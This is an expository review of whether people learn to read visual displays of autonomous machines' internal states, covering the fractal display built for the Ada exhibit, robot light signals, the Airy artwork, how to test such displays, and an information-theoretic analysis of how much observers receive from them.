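# Visual displays of an autonomous machine's internal states and intentions, and whether observers learn to read them

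## What it means to read a machine's state from a display

A state display is an image that changes with a machine's internal variables and is intended for human observers. It can be a strip of coloured lights on a robot, a picture on a screen, a projection on the floor or an abstract pattern. Engineers add such displays to autonomous machines, which select their actions without an operator, because people nearby often cannot tell what the machine is doing or will do next. In an early explicit proposal, a group in Zurich designed a display of fractal patterns for Ada, an exhibit at the Swiss national exhibition of 2002. Engineers have since built displays for robots, vehicles and neural networks, and each raises the question of whether people who watch the display judge the machine's state and predict its actions better than they would without it.

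A nurse walks past a delivery robot that has stopped in a hospital corridor. The robot may be waiting for a lift or computing a new route, or a motor may have failed. All three look the same from outside, but only the motor failure calls for a technician.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested a display of a robot's uncertainty in public. They built a robot that looked like an ordinary delivery robot, steered it by remote control, and had it get stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles at three locations over nine days. When the robot was supposedly uncertain, a pair of lenses flipped open to reveal a screen. The screen highlighted the object that the robot supposedly could not interpret, such as a puddle with leaves and reflected light, and showed a line of text and a request for help. In the first days most passers-by walked on without paying it much attention,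 and the researchers added a moving flagpole and later a beep. Because the uncertainty was staged, the study provides evidence about how bystanders react to such a display, but almost no evidence about whether a real one would be accurate.

People interpret a robot's behavior whether or not it has a display. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) discusses a robot that rotated on the spot to reset its navigation after losing track of its position. Observers seem to have thought it was trying to draw their attention to something nearby.

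### States, intentions and encodings

The microscopic state of the corridor robot is the values of all its internal variables at one moment, including every range reading, map cell and motor command. Van der Vyver, Christen and colleagues (2003), in *Towards genuine machine autonomy*, the paper behind the Ada display, point out that showing all these values helps nobody. A plot of every neuron's value in a neural network is complete but doesn't usefully represent what the machine is doing. They propose showing macroscopic states instead, which are groups of similar microscopic states that the display treats as one, such as "searching for a route" or "stuck".

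The variables also belong to different stages between the robot's sensors and its wheels. Sensory states record what the sensors detect (an obstacle two metres ahead), computational states record what the software is doing with that input (comparing two detours), and output states record what is sent to the motors (speed zero). A display of the output state would add little for the nurse, who can already see that the robot is standing still. She mostly lacks information about its computational states.

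Intentions are computational states that matter especially for prediction. The word "intention" here means an action or goal that the machine has selected but not yet carried out, and does not imply that the machine has a mind. For example, a machine intends to turn left when its planner has selected the turn but its wheels have not yet moved.

An encoding is the rule that assigns an image to each state, and a poor one can make the state impossible for any observer to read. For example, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested light signals on a mobile robot in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*. The robot's light strip pulsed green both when it was between missions and when it was planning its next objective. It pulsed red for an internal error and almost the same red for a blocked path. A nurse who saw red could tell that something was wrong,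 but not whether the robot was broken or needed her to move a trolley. If she saw green, she could not tell whether it was waiting or computing. No amount of practice with the light alone would enable her to distinguish these states.

People read red as a fault because they have met the convention in traffic lights and household devices since childhood, not because the color resembles a fault. An encoding that has no such convention and does not resemble what it stands for is a fully arbitrary code, and observers have to learn its meaning from scratch. Van der Vyver and colleagues chose fractal patterns of this kind for Ada because they wanted images without a ready-made human meaning, so that visitors would not project human emotions onto the machine.

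### What a robot can signal

In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and extracted 172 signals. They call all of these "intents", a broader use of the word than the one above, and sort them into four types.

| Type | What the signal conveys | Example in the review | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | an action the robot will perform | a robotic forklift projects its path onto the floor | 93 |
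| Attention | that a person should look at the robot or at some object | a household robot gently bumps a deaf user | 13 |
| State | the robot's own condition, or what it has detected around it | a screen reads "stop" or "moving" | 39 |
| Instruction | what a person should do so that the robot can go on | a robot asks someone to press a lift button | 27 |

The types of signal depend on one another. A state signal matters to most observers because they can deduce future motion from it, and an attention signal matters because observers must notice a display before they can read it. Pascher and colleagues also split the 39 state signals into self-perception (27) and world perception (12). This distinction is useful in the corridor because the nurse can check "I have detected a trolley" against what she sees, but not "motor fault".

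More than half of the signals in the research concern motion, and under a quarter concern state. The signals were usually meant for somebody supervising the robot (94 signals) and much less often for a bystander like the nurse (23).

### Neither an explanation nor a gesture

A verbal explanation gives a reason, usually for one decision, and needs a shared language. For example, "The way is blocked, please clear the obstacle" is an explanation with an instruction attached. A state display runs alongside the machine's behaviour, and the observer has to connect the two. The distinction is not sharp, since even a single word on a screen can serve as a state display if it changes moment by moment with the machine's internal variables, without giving reasons.

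The other neighbour is motion that reveals its own goal. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, draw the general line: communication is implicit when people infer what a robot has learned from its behaviour, and explicit when the robot's software extracts a signal for an interface. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, worked out the implicit case mathematically for a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects. Their observer sees the path so far, from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, and weighs each possible goal $G$ by Bayes' rule:

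$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path so far and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer expects efficient movement, so the model makes a path exponentially less probable as its cost $C$ (its length, for instance) rises: $P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is not always legible. For example, when a hand reaches straight for the object on the right, its goal stays unclear for a while. Swinging out to the right, away from the other object, would reveal the goal earlier, but the path would look odd.

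Observers can infer a machine's state from its path only when it is moving. The robot in the corridor is standing still, as it would be whether it was waiting, computing or failing. A separate display is useful because it can distinguish these states.

In research on signals in general, legibility now means how often observers interpret a signal correctly, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. Intuitiveness is how easy observers find a signal to understand without instruction. Schreiter and colleagues measured legibility by asking people after each signal what the robot had communicated, with six possible answers, and calculating the share of correct answers. They measured intuitiveness by then asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how difficult the signal had been to understand. The distinction matters for an arbitrary code, which could be baffling at first and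 still become highly legible with practice.

### Four tests of reading

Naming the current state is the weakest evidence that someone can read a display. A nurse who sees red on a robot's display and answers "error" may know this from traffic lights, and may have no idea what the robot does after an error. Naming is still worth testing, because an observer who confuses two states is unlikely to predict what the robot will do in either.

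To predict the robot's next action, the nurse also has to know that "searching for a route" usually ends with the robot backing out of the corridor. The measure is predictive accuracy, the share of the machine's next actions that observers forecast correctly, compared with chance or with observers who have no display. Research on explaining machine-learning models uses a closely related test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and call the basic task forward simulation.

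An observer who has learned the link between image and behaviour should also notice when the two don't match. Van der Vyver and colleagues claimed that people who watched Ada could do this. To test for this ability, an experimenter can feed the display data from another moment on some trials and ask observers whether the image matches the behaviour. The test must also include trials where they do match, or an observer who always answers "mismatch" would get a perfect score.

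The strongest test is whether the observer can correctly predict what the machine will do in situations they have not seen before. For example, someone who learned the display by watching a robot in corridors might then watch it at a lift door. Memorised pairs of image and action are not enough there, and the observer needs some grasp of what the state means for behaviour. The version of this test for machine-learning models is called counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal showed people an input, the model's output and an explanation, then changed the input and asked what the model would do.

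The ranking is rough, because noticing a crude mismatch, such as a frozen image on a moving robot, is easier than predicting the robot's next action. The ranking holds better when the mismatches are subtle, such as a plausible state shown at the wrong time.

### What a sound test needs

If observers with a display predict 70% of a robot's actions, that figure means very little without a comparison group. Hase and Bansal's participants had seen only examples of what two models did, with no explanations, when they predicted about 63% of the outputs of a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and about 71% for one that sorted people by income. Watching a robot for ten minutes probably teaches a good deal too, so one group has to watch it without the display and get the same amount of practice. Hase and Bansal compared the same people before and after they saw explanations,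 so a second look at the examples could account for part of any gain. Explanations can also make predictions worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures the change in people's accuracy once they have explanations, and its score can fall below zero if the explanations mislead them.

To control for the placebo effect, a second group should see a scrambled display, which shows the same images at the same pace but unconnected to the machine's state. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which buttons that supposedly regulated social media content, but did nothing, increased people's feelings of control and their trust in the system. Its literature search found eleven studies that compared a sham with a plain baseline and only four that compared a sham with a working system, the comparison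 needed here. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested all three conditions, though with language models as the judges instead of people. Accuracy was 45.0% without explanations, 47.9% with real ones and 45.8% with placebo ones, and the differences were not statistically significant.

To scramble a display whose code is arbitrary, the experimenter has to show images from unrelated moments. If the images are only swapped, so that the pattern for "stuck" now always means "searching", the display carries as much information as before and observers can learn it just as well.

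Legibility scores also have to be compared with chance. In the study by Schreiter and colleagues, which offered six answers, random guessing would score about 0.17, so the average legibility of 0.35 at a science museum was about twice that. But this baseline is too low if observers can predict the robot's usual behavior. If a robot resumes its route after eight stops out of ten, an observer who always answers "it will resume" is right 80% of the time without looking at the display. Hase and Bansal had a similar problem because people could do well by guessing the true answer and assuming that the model had got it right. They therefore balanced correct and incorrect model outputs. For a robot, this means including enough occasions on which it does something that a sensible onlooker would not expect.

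People must also be tested on situations other than those in which they learned the display. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and for prediction, so the explanation could give the answer away. With a robot, the problem is usually simpler, because if the recording continues until the wheels begin to turn, observers can predict the movement from the wheels instead of the display.

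### Ratings of trust and liking

Many studies ask people whether they trust the machine, like it or find the display clear. Such ratings may predict whether people will bother to look at a display, but they are poor evidence that anyone read it. Hase and Bansal collected ratings of explanation quality alongside their prediction tests and did not find that the ratings predicted which explanations helped. Figures from Schreiter and colleagues also show a gap between ratings and accuracy. Legibility, which reflects how often people read the signals correctly, fell from 0.65 in an online survey with videos to 0.35 in a museum where visitors watched the real robot. The intuitiveness score, which reflects how easy people found the signals to understand, fell only from 3.33 to 2.95.

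In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had participants judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught its errors better with explanations that showed similar meals. A good display should produce calibrated reliance rather than more trust, so that people follow it when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong.

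The same study is also a warning about prediction tests. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision, their preference reversed to the similar meals. A prediction task forces participants to pay attention to the machine, whereas the nurse in the corridor has patients to see and may glance at the display once or not at all.

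## Public exhibitions: the fractal display built for Ada, and what visitors understood

Unlike the nurse in the corridor, Ada's visitors had come to watch the machine, and some had queued for 90 minutes. Ada was a room in Neuchâtel that a team at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich had fitted with microphones, moving cameras, a full circle of projection screens and a floor of pressure-sensitive tiles that lit up. Its software used this equipment to track visitors, respond to their claps and play games with them. In *Collective Human Behavior in Interactive Spaces*, Eng, Mintz and Verschure report 553,700 visitors in about five months.

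An audience of that size could have provided very good evidence on whether people learn to read an abstract state display, but the papers on the display and on the visitors report no such test. They contain an argument for the display, a fairly detailed design, one informal observation about how people reacted to it, and questionnaires about the room as a whole.

### Why a machine might need a display

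Van der Vyver and colleagues define an autonomous machine as a system that develops by its own dynamics while it interacts with its environment. Their example is a snake-like robot whose way of crawling depends on how heavily it is loaded. The robot's rhythm comes from a rule called the tent map, which doubles a number $x$ if it is below one half and otherwise replaces it with $2(1-x)$. Without a load, the numbers jump chaotically between 0 and 1. A load sets a ceiling, and any higher result becomes the ceiling value. With a ceiling of 0.75, for example, the numbers settle into alternating between 0.75 and 0.5, which is a gait with two phases. A lighter load might raise the ceiling to 0.86, and the numbers would then repeat the sequence 0.86, 0.28, 0.56, which is a gait with three phases.

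No part of this robot's program chooses a gait, and no variable records the current one. A conventional robot has a controller that makes such choices, which people can query to find out what the robot is doing. The first premise of the argument for a display is that a machine without an explicit controller also lacks the component that would normally report its state.

The second premise is that the raw variables are no substitute. The embedding theorem shows that, in principle, a long enough recording of a single variable can be enough to reconstruct the dynamics of a whole system. But van der Vyver and colleagues point out that the reconstruction doesn't make the data any clearer to a person looking at them.

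Clusters of microscopic states are supposed to be easier to read. On this account, they exist because the world the machine senses is highly structured. A robot in a hospital keeps encountering corridors, doors and people, but rarely anything halfway between a door and a person. Its sensor values, and the values its software computes from them, should therefore fall into a limited number of recurring combinations, each of which can serve as a macroscopic state.

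Van der Vyver and colleagues reject speech as a way for the machine to report its state because it takes a lot of computing and not everyone shares the language. They take posture and facial expression as evidence that people can judge another's state by eye, but they don't want the machine to imitate either. Their concern is projected emotions, which also led them to fractals.

The first premise seems the weakest. A machine can lack a central controller and still have a few variables that are easy to name and report, such as battery charge or distance to the nearest obstacle. A controller doesn't guarantee readability either, since it may be a large neural network.

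Ada is also a poor example of a machine without a controller. Eng, Bäbler and colleagues (2002), in *Ada*, describe software that computed an overall goal value $H$, which they call Ada's "happiness":

$$H = f(g_s, g_r, g_i)$$

Here $g_s$ ("survival") reflected whether visitors kept flowing through the room and moving around in it, $g_r$ ("recognition") reflected how well the software had tracked and recorded individuals or groups, and $g_i$ ("interaction") reflected how many successful interactions had taken place, with games counting for more than simple interactions. A network of simulated neurons computed $H$ at the top level and combined it with other inputs to select the room's behaviour. When the exhibit was busy, the selection normally ran in a "hard" mode, which in its strictest form let one behaviour suppress all the others. Engineers could have read the winning behaviour directly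 from this part of the software. Van der Vyver and colleagues concede that Ada was only partially autonomous, and attribute this to each group's short time slot and the risk of experimenting during a public exhibition.

### From 166 variables to eight states

Van der Vyver and colleagues find macroscopic states using superparamagnetic clustering, a method from the physics of magnets. It treats every data point as a small magnet that can point in one of several directions. Neighbouring points pull each other into line, more strongly the closer they are, and a parameter that works like temperature counteracts the pull. At low values, all the magnets line up and the whole data set forms one cluster. As the parameter rises, the links across thinly populated regions break first, leaving groups of points that are aligned internally but not with each other. At very high values, each magnet points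 independently and no clusters remain. An advantage of the method is that the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

The worked example has 153 vectors, each recording the values of 166 variables at one moment. The algorithm sorts them into eight classes. The smallest class contains three vectors (2%), and the largest contains 26 (17%).

The user still has some influence over the number of classes. In the published diagram, one class splits further into three as the parameter rises, bringing the total to eight. Someone who stopped at a lower value might have reported six. Because there are fewer vectors than variables, it would also be useful to know whether the same classes appear in a second recording, but the example doesn't include one.

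More importantly, the example has no stated connection to Ada. Van der Vyver and colleagues say only that the data came from "a system", not what the 166 variables measured or what the system was doing when it was in each class. Ada's display took as input a list of states that the designers had defined and labelled beforehand, rather than clusters. The example therefore shows that an algorithm can compress one data set, but not that the compressed states of a working machine mean anything to an observer.

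It also leaves open whether such clusters would help with prediction. The algorithm groups microscopic states by how similar their values are, whereas an observer wants to know what the machine will do. If the corridor robot has 166 variables and one of them records a motor fault, a change in that variable barely alters the distance between two states, so the algorithm could easily put "waiting" and "broken" in the same class.

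### How the patterns are drawn

The display represents each state by a pair of numbers, $a$ and $b$, which a program turns into a picture. Starting from some point $(k_0, l_0)$, the program computes a long series of further points and plots them. Van der Vyver and colleagues give this rule as an example:

$$k_{t+1} = l_t - \sqrt{|b k_t - a|}\cdot \operatorname{sign}(k_t), \qquad l_{t+1} = k_t - a$$

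The sign function is $1$ for positive numbers and $-1$ for negative ones. Take $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and the starting point $(1, 0)$. The expression under the root is $|2 \cdot 1 - 1| = 1$, so $k_1 = 0 - 1 = -1$ and $l_1 = 1 - 1 = 0$. At the next step, the expression is $|2 \cdot (-1) - 1| = 3$. The program adds the root instead of subtracting it because $k_1$ is negative. This gives $k_2 = 0 + \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ and $l_2 = -1 - 1 = -2$.

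| Step | Rule as printed | Second part changed to $l_{t+1} = a - k_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (1.7, −2) | (1.7, 2) |
| 3 | (−3.6, 0.7) | (0.4, −0.7) |
| 4 | (3.6, −4.6) | (−1.1, 0.6) |
| 5 | (−7.1, 2.6) | (2.4, 2.1) |
| 6 | (6.5, −8.1) | (0.2, −1.4) |

With these values, the printed rule doesn't draw a usable pattern because the points keep moving further out. A well-known rule by the mathematician Barry Martin is almost identical but has $a - k_t$ in the second part. With that change, the points circle around the centre during these first steps. The subtraction in the printed formula may be reversed. The exhibition program evidently did draw patterns, so a misprint would not affect the display.

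Van der Vyver and colleagues give several reasons for using such patterns. The rule takes little computation and produces a great variety of shapes. The patterns repeat similar structures at different scales, which is supposed to let people grasp them quickly. They also change fairly smoothly overall as $a$ and $b$ change, so similar states can have similar images. But nobody can predict exactly from $a$ and $b$ what a pattern will look like, and the designers had to generate many and choose among them.

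Van der Vyver and colleagues chose patterns for 27 states, arranged on three axes: satisfaction to frustration, joy to sadness, and surprise to dullness. Each axis had a minus, a neutral and a plus level, which gives 27 combinations if a state has one level on every axis. However, they also call the axes mutually exclusive, and if only one applied at a time, there would be nine states. Observers would then have a third as many patterns to learn, which matters because it is far from obvious that people can tell 27 apart. The published picture shows only the six extremes, and it labels the opposite of surprise "disappointment" where the text has "dullness".

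The designers ordered the patterns along each axis by a mathematical measure of complexity. An observer who noticed this could have inferred that a more intricate pattern meant more of some quality, without memorising every image.

The current state appeared as a red pattern in the middle of the screen. It was typically drawn from a few thousand points over a couple of seconds, so visitors could see it take shape. When the next pattern began, the old one moved outward onto a ring, and older ones moved to rings further out, growing as they went and fading towards the edge of the screen. Showing this short history was sensible, since a machine that has just become "frustrated" after a long spell of "satisfaction" may well behave differently from one that has alternated between the two.

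### Emotion labels on a display meant to avoid them

The designers chose fractals to prevent emotional projection, but their choice of axes conflicts with that aim by having the fractals represent joy, sadness and frustration.

In the designers' defence, the labels may have been only internal names. A visitor who never saw the word "sadness" could have learned that a certain pattern came before the room went quiet, without thinking of any human feeling. But they say they selected the forms "best expressing" each quality, so they evidently thought some fractals looked more joyful or more frustrated than others. If visitors shared that impression, the images already had a meaning and the code was not fully arbitrary. The designers could easily have checked this by showing the six extreme patterns to people who had never seen Ada and asking them to match each one to a label. Random guessing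 would give one correct match on average.

The rest of the exhibit did nothing to discourage such projections. The Institute of Neuroinformatics' *ada@expo.02 fact sheet* describes Ada as a creature that "lives, behaves, communicates and feels". *Live soundscape composition based on synthetic emotions* (Wassermann, Eng and colleagues, 2003) describes a language of sound and light meant to communicate moods and emotions. Visitors had already heard that the room had feelings, so they may have seen feelings even in a neutral image.

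### The claim that observers learned

The evidence that anybody learned to read the patterns is a two-sentence remark by van der Vyver and colleagues. They write that even observers with minimal experience found it "immediately clear" when Ada's inner states were not driving the patterns, because the patterns didn't seem to fit the behaviour.

This result would be impressive if it held up, because noticing a mismatch is one of the four tests of reading described earlier. But the remark doesn't include the number of observers, the number of mismatches, or how often people suspected a mismatch when the display was working properly.

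A separate server program passed Ada's values to the program that drew the patterns. If that connection failed, the screen may have kept drawing the same pattern while the room changed from blue to yellow and the music grew louder. Anyone could notice that without having learned any of the patterns. People with hardly any experience noticed at once when the display was unconnected, which if anything suggests that the mismatch was crude, since it would be surprising if they had learned a code of up to 27 unfamiliar images in a few minutes.

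Van der Vyver and colleagues present their observation as a demonstration that the approach is feasible, and it may show that the system ran and that its images seemed to some people to belong to the room. They also make the broader claim that observers can learn to judge and predict the machine's behaviour from the display. To support that, they would have needed to collect people's predictions at the beginning and end of a period of watching, and they report no such predictions.

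### What visitors saw

Eng, Mintz and colleagues (2006), in *An Investigation of Collective Human Behavior in Large-Scale Mixed Reality Spaces*, describe the route through the exhibit. While queuing, visitors read a leaflet and saw a ten-minute film. Groups of about 25 to 30 then walked through a tunnel whose interactive stations introduced Ada's components. They watched the previous group from behind one-way mirrors before entering the main room themselves. Afterwards they went to the "brainarium", where screens displayed Ada's internal states in real time and windows let them watch the next group in the main room. Each part took about five minutes.

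The team prepared visitors this thoroughly because of an earlier trial. Eng and colleagues had tested a smaller system at a Zurich city festival in July 2001, and one of the two main lessons was that the room had to communicate its intentions clearly, through effective cues and preparation beforehand.

Van der Vyver and colleagues don't say where in the exhibit the fractals appeared. The brainarium is the most likely place. Eng and colleagues list drifting textures, a rock surface and live video for the screens in the main room, but no fractals.

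The brainarium was a good setting for learning to read a display, because visitors could see the internal states and the resulting behaviour side by side. But they had little time. The room ran through six modes in a fixed order, and one cycle took about as long as a visitor's stay.

| Mode | Average length | Floor | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 35 s | slow pulses of blue | blue ripples and splashing noises followed people's steps |
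| Wake | 24 s | bright yellow, fading | each visitor received a coloured tile |
| Explore | 103 s | light grey | blinking tiles invited visitors to follow them |
| Group | 33 s | black | as in Explore, with darker colours and ominous music |
| Game | 64 s | green with red borders | visitors chased a "ball" of light |
| End | 35 s | red waves towards the exit | moving tiles led people out |

This cycle would have made Ada hard to use for a prediction test. An observer who always answered "Explore" would have named the current mode correctly 35% of the time without looking. The floor colour alone distinguished all six modes, and anyone who had seen one full cycle could predict the next mode from the order. To test the fractals, researchers would have had to ask observers about something less obvious, such as which visitor the software would single out next, or whether a group was about to succeed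 in a game.

### What the questionnaires measured

Eng and colleagues handed out questionnaires as visitors left the main room, before they reached the brainarium. If the fractals were in the brainarium, none of these visitors had seen them yet. The answers can still show how people interpreted the main room's lights, sounds and images, many of which also depended on the machine's internal state.

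Visitors rated their agreement with 16 statements on a scale from 1 to 10. Under normal conditions, they agreed most that they had followed the patterns on the floor (8.48) and least that they had looked more at the big screen (4.23). They also agreed more that Ada had reacted to them through the floor lights (7.25) than through the patterns on the screens (5.65). A likely reason is that the lights appeared at a visitor's feet and responded within moments, while the screens surrounded everybody. These results suggest that a separate screen may be a poor way to explain a machine, at least to people who are busy interacting with it.

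The statement "I felt that Ada is a kind of creature" averaged 4.61, the lowest of the four overall ratings, despite the publicity. But the answers varied widely, and Eng and colleagues infer that a considerable minority accepted the idea. Some visitors waved goodbye as they left, and some wrote to Ada in the guest book.

The team then changed one feature of the room at a time and compared the answers with those from normal operation. They also varied group size.

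| Change | Questionnaires | Ratings that differed significantly from normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound almost off | 136 | Ada's hearing lower, Ada's eyesight higher, looking at the screen lower |
| Plain dark blue screen background | 58 | Ada's hearing lower |
| No camera images on the screens | 55 | screen patterns lower, looking at the screen lower, Ada's hearing lower, imitating others lower |
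| No instructions from guides | 60 | looking at the screen lower, making noise lower |
| About 15 people instead of 27 | 76 | Ada's eyesight, the floor lights and "a kind of creature" higher |
| About 32 people instead of 27 | 77 | Ada's hearing and making noise lower |

In the best-known result, visitors rated Ada's hearing lower when the sound was almost off, although the microphones worked as before. Eng and colleagues had already reported this in 2005, commenting that people seemed to blame the silence on "deafness rather than its being mute". If that is right, visitors noticed that the room was quiet but misjudged the machine's internal state by attributing the quiet to the wrong component.

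To show that visitors did not rate Ada's sound output lower, both papers cite question 11, which asked whether the visitors themselves had made more noise. The question about Ada's sound effects and music was number 7, so the citation is probably a numbering mistake. The conclusion probably still holds, because both papers set out to list the significant changes and question 7 is not among them.

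The comparison group is a larger problem, because all six conditions share it. Its 74 or 86 people (the text and the table differ) gave Ada's hearing an average rating of 6.74. If they happened to give unusually high ratings, every condition would look like a drop. That could explain why visitors rated Ada's hearing lower in four of the six conditions, including one in which the only change was a plain background on the screens. Eng and colleagues instead suggest that people associate a darker, more static room with quiet, and quiet with deafness.

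Other figures make this quite plausible. In a second part of the research, two psychologists picked out the most active and the most passive visitors, again during normal operation. The active visitors rated Ada's hearing 5.78 and the passive ones 5.60, both about one point lower than the comparison group. With groups of this size, the p-value reported for the silent condition, 0.019, also corresponds to a drop of about one point. The most active and most passive visitors are not a representative sample, so their ratings don't refute the finding, but the deafness explanation is still only a good hypothesis for others to test.

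The number of tests is another reason for caution. Sixteen questions in each of the first four conditions make 64 comparisons, of which about three would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Eng and colleagues report ten significant results, several with p-values only just below 0.05.

The condition without camera images is more relevant to the fractal display. Normally, visitors who followed the blinking tiles for long enough saw their own picture on the surrounding screens. When the team switched these pictures off, visitors looked at the screens less, but their rating of the statement that Ada had reacted by projecting their image did not change significantly. Eng and colleagues were surprised that visitors apparently imagined something that had never happened.

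A milder interpretation is that people choose a middling number when they are unsure. The passive visitors, few of whom can have earned a picture, still rated the same statement 4.71 during normal operation. Either way, visitors' answers did not reflect the absence of an image that should have shown their own face. This seems at odds with the claim that observers saw immediately when abstract patterns no longer matched the machine's state.

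Similarly, none of the four changes to the room significantly affected visitors' overall ratings of how much they liked Ada, how happy they felt, how far they thought it had influenced them, or whether they considered it a creature. Yet in all four conditions people stepped on and off tiles significantly less often than usual, and the drop was largest when there were no guides to tell them what to do. So the ratings did not reflect changes that affected how visitors moved. Bullivant, in *Ada*, an article for architects, called the public reaction overwhelmingly positive, but visitors could have reacted that way while understanding very little.

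Active visitors liked Ada more than passive ones did, giving the statement that they liked it an average of 7.45 against 5.88. Eng and colleagues conclude that interaction leads to a stronger sense of Ada's presence, but people who already liked the room may have been more willing to take part. The difference on the statement about a creature, 4.80 against 3.80, was not statistically significant.

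Eng and colleagues considered some stronger interventions and thought that a delay between visitors' actions and the room's responses might have disrupted the experience more, but they had to avoid spoiling the visit for a paying public. A harmless version of the delay was possible in the brainarium, where the screens could have shown some groups the live internal states and other groups a recording from an hour earlier, with a single question at the exit about whether the display had matched the room. Roughly 20,000 groups passed through during the exhibition, and a few dozen would have been enough for a useful answer.

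### Forest and weather instead of fractals

The artwork in *Airy* (Chen, Xu and Qu, 2025) takes the opposite approach to choosing images. Two industrial robot arms hold opposite edges of a sheet of very light silk and try to fling it upwards. The artists trained each arm's policy, its rule for choosing actions, in a simulator. An arm is rewarded only when the silk reaches a new record height and is penalized for every movement, so the best strategy is to wait and then make a few decisive lifts.

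A projector projects a picture of a forest onto the silk. As the silk rises, the picture scrolls from moss and ferns past the trunks to the treetops and then open sky. Software uses sensors in the joints to estimate how well the arms' movements are synchronised, and the weather in the picture changes with that estimate.

| Timing of the two arms | Weather |
|---|---|
| in step | clear sun, drifting pollen |
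| small lag | light overcast, soft wind |
| growing lag or jitter | mist, distant thunder |
| sudden split | lightning, hard rain |

If the tension in the silk or the force in an arm's joints rises suddenly, the arms move more gently and the scene turns a dim blue.

Chen and colleagues make the display intuitive by relying on associations people already have, such as that a thunderstorm means trouble. This creates the problem that the Ada paper warned about. The storm represents a difference in timing between two arms, but the audience sees a quarrel. Neither arm has a goal of beating the other beyond its score, and a badly timed lift can produce the same lightning as a selfish one.

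The display's one real strength is that it uses signals that also matter for control. Chen and colleagues report that the arms' controllers use both the height of the silk and the timing estimate, so a storm reflects information that helps control the arms and is not just decoration.

However, the audience probably cannot read "robot intent" from the projection, despite the work's subtitle. Each policy selects a lift size, a moment for the snap and a pause before the arm moves, which are intentions in the sense defined earlier. The projection shows none of these, only how high the silk is, which everyone can see, and how well the arms are currently synchronised, which a careful observer could probably see too. An observer might still learn that the silk tends to stall during a storm, but the storm begins only after the arms have fallen out of step.

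According to the abstract, observations at five international exhibitions indicate that audiences "consistently read" the robots' strategies, conflict and cooperation. The body of the paper contains no such data. Chen and colleagues explain there that their argument relies on internal recordings and the logic of the design "rather than audience ratings", and they call their findings provisional.

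Chen and colleagues identify five recurring episodes in those recordings, such as a clear ascent or a clash followed by a recovery, and check that the weather matches the timing of the arms. The two match, but the software selects the weather from the timing, so a mismatch would only have revealed a programming error. They say that a long spell of clear sky while the arms were out of step would be a strong counterexample. That would count against the software, but it would not show what anyone in the audience had understood.

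Watching people at exhibitions can still show whether they stop, how long they stay and what they say to each other. If visitors in several countries kept saying the lightning meant the silk was about to tear, the artists would have learned that their metaphor was misleading. Five venues are better than one because a reaction that recurs in all of them is unlikely to depend on one local audience or one guide.

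Showing the piece at more venues cannot separate the effect of the weather from that of the arms and the silk, because the audience sees them all at the same time. People who groan when the silk drops would probably groan without the thunder. Baffled visitors may have left without commenting, and those who did comment may have read an explanation on the wall. Chen and colleagues plan larger evaluations, including conditions with a different mapping between signals and weather. If some audiences saw sunshine when the arms fell out of step and still described the robots as cooperating, the weather would be shaping what people believed about the arms. The artists would also have to run the piece with the projector off to find out whether the normal weather helps audiences predict the next lift.

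## Theory: which states to show, and how many an observer can tell apart

Decades before visitors saw Ada's 27 patterns, psychologists had measured how many different signals a person can tell apart. They treated the person as a communication channel that takes in a signal and gives an answer. With a state display, the channel starts earlier, at the machine's state, and still ends at the observer's answer. Information can be lost either when the encoding gives several states the same image or when the observer confuses images that differ.

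### Measuring what an observer receives

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Eight equally likely states carry three bits, because it takes three halvings (eight to four, four to two, two to one) to single out one of them. More generally, the uncertainty about a state $S$ is its entropy, $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$. The mutual information between the state and the observer's answer $R$ is the part of this uncertainty that the answer removes:

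$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S)$$

Here $H(S \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the state that remains after hearing the answer, and $H(R \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the state.

Suppose an observer of the eight states is right 70% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 0.3/7, or about 0.043. All eight answers are equally frequent overall, so $H(R)$ is 3 bits, and

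$$H(R \mid S) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{7} \approx 0.36 + 1.36 = 1.72$$

The observer receives 3 − 1.72 = 1.28 bits. An observer would receive more, about 1.58 bits, by reading a display of only three equally likely states without error.

With eight equally likely states and 70% accuracy, an observer gets at least 1.28 bits of information from the display. If the observer only confuses states within fixed pairs, such as "searching" with "computing", each answer still identifies the right pair, and the information rises to 2.12 bits. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so a full table of which states people confused is more useful.

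Measuring information in bits can also make a weak result look weaker. The robot signals that Schreiter and colleagues tested had an average legibility of 0.65 online and 0.35 in a museum. If people were choosing among six equally frequent states and spread their errors evenly, these scores correspond to 0.84 and 0.14 bits, so the information fell to about a sixth while legibility roughly halved.

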